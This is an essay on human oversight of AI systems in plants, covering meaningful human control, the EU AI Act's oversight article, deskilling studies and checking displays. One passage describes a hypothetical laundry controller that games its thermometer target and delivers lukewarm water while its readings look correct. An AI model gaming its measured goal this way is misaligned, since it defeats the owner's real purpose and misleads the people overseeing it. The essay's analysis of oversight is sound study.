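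The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even if everybody means well. The programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

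Tracing therefore requires the responsible person to have some competence. The person does not have to reason better than the machine, but signing off without understanding is not enough. This requirement is a good answer to the worry about formalities, but it is demanding, since few people may understand a large AI system well enough to foresee its effects in a power station.

Neither condition requires an operator. The system must track human reasons, but these can be the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, and possibly not the driver's own interpretation of them. By the same logic, a station with an empty control room could be under meaningful human control.

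It can also be unclear whether a system tracks the right reasons. On the night of the storm, a machine that shuts down at 100 units follows the legislators' rule, but a machine that keeps running may be following their reason for the rule, which was to protect life. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Control also does not make a system good. A commander satisfies both conditions if he deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

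### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state.

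These rules do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the article's new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of heating and electricity, so the earlier date would probably apply to an AI system responsible for the power station's safety.

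One reason for the delay is that the detailed technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. It is therefore too early to know how much an overseer will need to understand in practice.

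Article 14 does not reserve a level of the abstraction hierarchy for people, so an overseer can reverse a decision about a valve or one about priorities. The overseer does not decide what the system is for, because the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The legislators chose the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer has a right to refuse and a claim to the information needed to use that right well.

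A right to refuse is not entirely neutral, because stopping can also cause harm. On the night of the storm, halting in a safe state means shutting down the reactor, which cuts off the ventilators. The supervisor can press the button, but Article 14 gives her no authority to exceed the release limit, and it does not rank the health of the patients against that of the people downwind.

The article comes closest to a distinctively human task in its rule on remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance. At least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. Even this rule does not require the two people to be better than the machine at recognising faces.

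### A machine that always knows what its owner would want

Suppose the laundry's owner buys a machine that perfectly predicts her considered wishes, meaning what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for as long as she liked. When a heating element fails, the machine predicts that she would choose 4 kilograms of water per second at 40 °C over 5 kilograms at 34 °C, and it makes the change at once without needing to ask her.

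She now has no advantage in skill, even about her own wishes, since the machine can predict the result of her thinking before she starts. But the purpose still comes from her, because if she had cared more about the amount of water, the machine would have supplied 5 kilograms. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it tracks her reasons perfectly.

Whether the machine is under her control also depends on tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be highly intelligent and responsive to reasons but still outside human control if nobody understands and endorses what it does, and they compare this to the behaviour of someone who has been brainwashed. An owner who believed she had bought an ordinary thermostat would similarly lack control, even if the results suited her. She can gain it by learning what the machine does and choosing to rely on it. In their example,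 someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Her part in running the tank could therefore shrink to a single informed decision, perhaps with a review every few years.

Suppose she looks at the tank and orders the machine to go back to 5 kilograms, and the machine predicts that she would withdraw the order after an hour's thought. Obeying would go against her considered wishes, but refusing would overrule what she wants now in favor of what she would want after more thought. One way to resolve this is to ask whether, on reflection, she would want to be overruled. She might want protection from her hasty decisions, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or she might want the machine to obey her about her own laundry even when she is wrong.

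This is enough for the machine to act on that afternoon, but it does not answer the philosophical question. People who value making decisions only because it usually leads to good results will think the owner has lost nothing. Those who think running one's own affairs matters in itself will want the machine to obey her until she has agreed to something else, because a prediction that she would agree is not an agreement. The second view is more persuasive for a city than for a laundry. Even a perfect forecast of an election does not put anyone in office, and the losing side would have good reason to object if the authorities cancelled the vote because of it.

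The machine also predicts one person's wishes, while most plants serve many people. Perfect predictions for every citizen would not settle the dispute over homes, greenhouses and salmon. Some wishes also form only through the effort of deciding. If the machine always acts first, the owner may never do that thinking, and the machine will increasingly act on wishes she might have formed but never did.

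### Frames, regulators and governments

If machines can reason about purposes, people might look for a role at a higher level. Lundberg and Johansson put frames on a sixth level, outside the activity or system that the other five describe. On the night of the storm, the purposes that apply depend on whether this is normal operation or an emergency. Perhaps people should decide which it is, and the machine should work out how to serve the purposes that apply.

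But the original argument applies to frames as well as purposes. An AI system with access to weather reports, the state of the grid and the hospital's generators could well recognise the emergency before anyone else, but it could not declare one. Where the law gives officials special powers in an emergency, those powers normally begin when someone entitled to declare the emergency does so. The added level therefore has the same division between competence and authority as the level below it.

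The same thing happens in Rasmussen's hierarchy of organisations. If the supervisor's reasoning is no longer needed, people might move up to the regulator's office and then to parliament. But an AI system could draft the regulator's rules and predict the effects of a law, and a machine might learn the work at any level that people claim because of their skill, however high. Moving up delays their replacement for a time that depends on how fast the machines improve.

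Moving up a level can keep authority with people, because legislatures consist of people and can remain so whatever machines are able to do. But it doesn't protect the supervisor's job, because she is not a legislator. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction within oversight, partly echoing Rasmussen. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others redesign or retrain the system when its results drift over weeks, and others enforce regulations and contracts. In a hospital, these might be a radiologist, a system designer and a compliance officer. If the hospital removed the radiologist from the process, it could still truthfully report that people oversee the AI system, but nobody would check an individual patient's scan before the doctors acted on it.

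Distance also weakens the upper levels' control. Rasmussen observed that management changes more slowly than technology, and legislation more slowly still. An AI system may change what the station's purpose means in practice long before a detailed rule is ready. Broader laws avoid the delay but leave more for the system to interpret. Rasmussen also pointed out that no control system performs better than the channel through which it measures results. Regulators and legislators learn about a plant from incident reports, operating reviews and accident investigations. If AI systems come to write most of these, regulators and legislators will depend on the systems' own accounts of their performance.

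The chain of purposes does not end cleanly at government either. In his study of shipping accidents, Rasmussen found that the industry influenced the legislators who were supposed to control it, and that shipowners influenced the societies that classify ships. Public opinion also influences governments, and the public includes the residents who want warm rooms and no radioactive release. Someone who keeps asking who set each purpose will therefore eventually return to the people the station is supposed to serve, rather than reach a final authority.

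These people do not need a level of their own to matter. Their standing doesn't depend on reasoning better than anyone else, so they don't lose it when something reasons better than they do. But that standing alone gives them no control over the station. If the machine misreads what they want, they depend on a vote, a court, a regulator or a supervisor to correct it, and whoever acts for them must be able to tell that something has gone wrong.

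## Judging purpose without knowledge of the levels below

Whoever acts for the residents has to notice when the power station stops serving them. One arrangement would give a human supervisor the level of functional purpose and leave the other four levels to an AI system. The supervisor would know that the residents want warm rooms and no radioactive release, and would judge the system's actions against those aims.

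Rasmussen's means-ends relations make it hard to judge whether a system serves its purpose without knowing the levels below. The station keeps homes warm by moving heat, it moves heat by circulating water, and it circulates water with pumps. To tell whether the station is serving its purpose, the supervisor must either observe the result or understand how the lower functions produce it. She can check whether a flat is warm, but she can't observe an accident that a safety system is supposed to prevent, so she can judge that system only by knowing what it would do and why.

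### Why the interlock is there

Suppose an interlock stops operators from starting a standby pump when the pressure in its inlet pipe is low. On the freezing evening when the station loses part of its cooling, that pump might make up the loss. If the designer only wanted to spare the pump from wear, overriding the interlock to restore the cooling is worthwhile even if it ruins the pump. If the designer feared that a pump running dry would shake a pipe of radioactive water until it cracked, overriding the interlock could cause a radioactive release. The supervisor cannot work out which reason applies from the station's purposes alone, because they are the same in both cases.

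Rasmussen and Goodstein found that such reasons seldom reach operators. They listed mistaken overrides of automatic safety actions among the major problems in predicting how safe a plant will be. They also observed that people usually need more information to notice and correct their own mistakes than to carry out a procedure. Plants tried to make up for the missing information with on-call technical supervisors and, in the nuclear industry, with resident advisers and support centres. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted the reasons to be available in the control room itself, and suggested a computer program for collecting them.

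An AI system that can search every design document would make this much easier, provided somebody wrote the reasons down. But if a controller learned its behaviour from data, there may be no record of why it follows a particular rule, because no designer chose that rule.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People can also learn about the lower levels by working with them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes this experience away from the people who supervise it.

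Experienced operators change a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners make it oscillate around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when it fails. The operator is also likely to need more skill than usual then, since operators normally take over only when something has gone wrong.

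Understanding also fades. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. Bainbridge thought that operators would retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Many supervisors of her time had previously run their plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills the next generation would not have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for its behavior.

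Bainbridge also considered someone who supervises a computer's decisions only from a higher level. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear what the supervisor would base that on, and Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

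She drew on studies of process operators and of how long people can stay vigilant. Her conclusions about later generations were partly a forecast, which researchers can now test by studying professionals who work with AI.

### Looking for polyps without the AI system

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Whether doctors used it depended on the date, so they still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after.

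The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients in the later period included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have adenomas less often. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the two groups could still differ in other ways, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

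*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence contested, partly because two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination is a weak objection, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A stronger objection is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, which matter most, as before.

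A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI system. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
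|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Three of the experienced doctors did better afterwards than before, and three did worse.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it and may have lost little skill as a result. The less experienced group had almost two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*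 welcomes a reassuring Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, but Pedersen and colleagues note that practice could also have hidden a loss over that study's three years.

Even a clear loss of skill at spotting polyps would confirm only part of Bainbridge's argument, because spotting them is largely a trained visual habit. A doctor who misses more polyps still knows what the examination is for and what a missed cancer means to the patient.

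### Programmers and code they did not write

Studies of programmers address understanding more directly. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster.

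InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use the AI, so greater curiosity may explain the higher scores. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that the trial shows how people acquire a skill, not how they lose one over the years.

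Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they read only the description. After both programs had passed the tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participants did not know that they would have to look for errors.

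Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code from the chatbot sessions and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors. For such small programs this is worthwhile, unless one of the missed errors is serious. Memory explains some of the difference, since participants said they recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the chatbot code. The chatbot was a fairly small model, and the study did not cover agents that write whole programs.

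A study by Balepur and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, bears most directly on purpose. Fifty-four students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent did substantially worse than those who used the chatbot on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. They presumably still knew why they wanted a website, but they lacked the link between that purpose and the parts of the code.

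Good results can hide a lack of knowledge of the levels below. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that students working on an existing program did better with an AI assistant but understood the program no better. Those who understood it well went back to inspect what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others. In a survey of practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% said they always or often checked AI-generated code, yet 64.2% named reduced understanding as a problem. One participant had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could check what it did but not its code.

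People do not always know how much understanding they have lost. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, higher ratings of one's own understanding went with faster searching, but 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs equally. Simões-Marques cites a less encouraging study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's reasoning scores but led them to overestimate their performance. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

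The evidence outside programming is more mixed. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), based on interviews with recruiters, describes junior staff who had come to doubt they could do parts of the job without AI. It also describes recruiters who used AI to learn about the technologies in a job description.

These studies support a narrower claim than Bainbridge's. People who hand over the detailed work tend to understand the product less well, at least soon afterwards, though this probably depends on how they use the AI. Nobody has yet followed supervisors long enough to show that years of handing over such work make them worse judges of whether a system serves its purpose.

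### A thermometer beside a heater

The laundry's tank can show why the missing links matter. Its owner installs an AI controller and tells it to keep the tank's thermometer at 40 °C as cheaply as possible. The water in the tank mixes poorly, and the thermometer sits beside the third heating element. The controller learns by trial and error that it can hold the reading at 40 °C by running the third element all the time and the other four a little over half the time. This cuts the power from 627 kilowatts to 418. With 5 kilograms of water per second entering at 10 °C, the laundry now receives water at

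10 + 418 / (5 × 4.18) = 30 °C.

The controller has met its measured goal exactly and defeated the real one. Each level gives the owner different evidence.

| Level | What the owner can see | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional purpose** | The temperature and flow are on target, and the electricity bill is a third lower. | The new controller is a success. |
| **Abstract function** | The heaters supply 418 kilowatts, but warming this much water to 40 °C takes 627. | At least one reading must be wrong or misleading. |
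| **Generalized function** | Pumping, heating and temperature control all seem to work. | No function has obviously failed. |
| **Physical function** | The third element never switches off. | The controller favours one element, for some reason. |
| **Physical form** | The thermometer is next to that element. | The reading describes a small pocket of hot water. |

The mismatch first becomes visible at the level of abstract function, and its cause at the level of physical form. An owner who looks only at the top of the display has no reason to look further, because it shows a measurement in place of the purpose itself. Bainbridge described a related problem in ordinary control systems, which can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

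The owner could check more easily by walking into the laundry and putting her hand in the water. This takes no knowledge of heat balances, and it works because lukewarm water is easy to notice and does little harm. If the controller had instead saved money by weakening the protection against scalding, she could have felt the water every day for a year and not found out until somebody was burned.

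Doctors use the adenoma detection rate because it predicts how well colonoscopy prevents cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that AI systems raise this rate, particularly by finding very small growths. They also lead doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may add costs and anxiety without preventing cancer. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections reduce deaths. A hospital manager who follows only the detection rate sees an improvement and may not think to ask, as a doctor who knows the kinds of polyp would, which ones the system is finding.

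### Displays, checkpoints and smaller agents

Displays could show supervisors the links they are missing. Showing balances and functions on a screen helped people find faults in the DURESS experiments, and showing links between levels helped people catch bad automated advice in the air traffic experiment by Borst and colleagues. For AI that writes software, Oertel and colleagues cite a test by Chou and colleagues in which a graph of an agent-built project shifted 16 developers' understanding towards how its components were related. This is promising, but the sample was small, and understanding how components connect is only a step towards judging whether they serve the right purpose.

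In *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, Obolonkova (2025) applied the abstraction hierarchy to a model that predicts people's occupations from text. The hierarchy connects the features behind a prediction to purposes such as fairness, and the display flags occupations for which the data or the model's reasoning look unbalanced. Obolonkova demonstrated the method on the model's own predictions. Testing whether the display improves decisions would require an experiment with people who rely on such predictions.

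Simões-Marques addresses agents that take over intentions as well as tasks. Users of older software chose each step, whereas the user of an agent states an outcome and some limits, and the agent works out the subgoals. According to Simões-Marques, the user gets too little feedback while the agent works and may also feel more in control than they are. Besides the display based on the abstraction hierarchy, the proposed remedies include checkpoints at which the user approves the agent's subgoals, a view of the options the agent rejected, and questions from the agent when it is unsure what the user wants. The proposal is conceptual and draws on other researchers' studies.

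At such a checkpoint, the tank's controller might ask the owner to approve the subgoal "keep the thermometer at 40 °C". She would probably agree, since that is what she asked for. If the display also compared the heat supplied with the heat required, she would have a reason to refuse.

In the European project AI4REALNET, Dettling and colleagues instead want people to direct many small agents. They argue that explanations alone do not help enough, because people are still left accepting or rejecting work they did not do. They propose testing whether each agent has a clear purpose, takes steps that people can follow, and does a self-contained job of a manageable size. An agent that reports how much heat the tank needs would probably pass these tests, and one that "runs the tank cheaply" would fail. The project plans to evaluate performance and human acceptance later, so there are no results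 from people yet. Using small agents may also lose some of the speed and skill that make a large AI system attractive.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She also noted that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Both remedies make daily work less efficient in return for a benefit on rare occasions. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes an economic model of a firm that accepts lower output to keep its workers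 able to step in when the AI fails.

### Machines that check machines

A supervisor who can't check an AI system could ask another one to do it. Dettling and colleagues mention a design called "arguing machines", in which two independently trained systems consider the same problem and a person steps in when they disagree. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only

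0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%, of the time.

The calculation assumes independence. Two controllers that both read the thermometer beside the third element will both report that the water is at 40 °C, however differently their makers trained them. A much simpler program that could read the electricity meter would catch the error, because for this kind of fault, having different evidence matters more than the checker's sophistication.

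Someone also has to settle the disagreements, which are likely to be the difficult cases, and that person no longer practises on the easy ones. The computer checks that Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed would help such a person without taking over, because the computer would show the balances but make no recommendation. An AI checker could do the same by showing the owner the two figures, 418 and 627, instead of a verdict that the controller is unsafe. She would still have to know why the difference matters, but that is much easier to learn than how to run the tank.

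Dettling and colleagues do not report how people perform with arguing machines, and the studies of programmers above tested how well people check on their own. It is therefore still unclear how far AI help would improve a supervisor's judgement of purpose.

### Boards that cannot fly the aircraft

This may seem to ask too much. An airline's directors set its goals without being able to fly, and a hospital's managers oversee surgeons whose operations they could not perform. Large organisations would be impossible if everyone in charge had to master the work below them. If people can direct experts whose work they do not fully understand, they should be able to direct AI systems in the same way.

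Judging work does take less skill than doing it. A director need not know how to repair an engine to ask why repairs have doubled. The three computer scientists who verified and simplified an AI system's ideas for a spanning-tree algorithm did not have to come up with those ideas themselves, but they knew the field well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats solid knowledge of the subject as a precondition for intervening, and warns that even experts rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their speciality.

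Directors also have help that a lone supervisor lacks. The head of engineering understands the airline's safety targets and its maintenance programme, the chief mechanic understands the programme and the engines, and so on down to the person doing the repairs. Nobody needs to know all five levels as long as somebody understands each pair of neighbouring levels and can speak up. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight of AI similarly. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a safety officer watches for drift in the AI system, and both need ways to communicate with the radiologists on the front line.

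If an AI system takes over all the levels below purpose, this chain of people disappears and the directors depend on the system's own reports. The chain may already be weak at the middle level, since Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues found in interviews that neither managers nor operational staff worked mainly there. Outside auditors could replace some of the lost knowledge, but they would also need a place to learn the work.

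Rasmussen and Goodstein listed what cooperation between people depends on, including a shared sense of each other's likely goals and values, moral obligations, and clear responsibility if something goes wrong. A manager who tells a plumber to fix the hot water cheaply does not have to add that he should heat the water and not just the thermometer. The manager can rely on the plumber to understand the request and to want to avoid a complaint. A supervisor has less reason to rely on an AI system in this way when she cannot yet predict its failures, although experience may give her more reason.

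A board can also spend a month on an inquiry and call in experts, while a supervisor deciding whether to override an interlock may have ten minutes.

The comparison therefore holds best for work like the laundry's. The owner can feel the water, customers complain if it is cold, and a bad week does little lasting harm, so she can direct the controller by its results and replace it if they are poor. The comparison holds much less well for the power station's protective systems, whose results may not show for decades. The supervisor there needs to know why the interlock exists, or be able to reach someone who does within the ten minutes.
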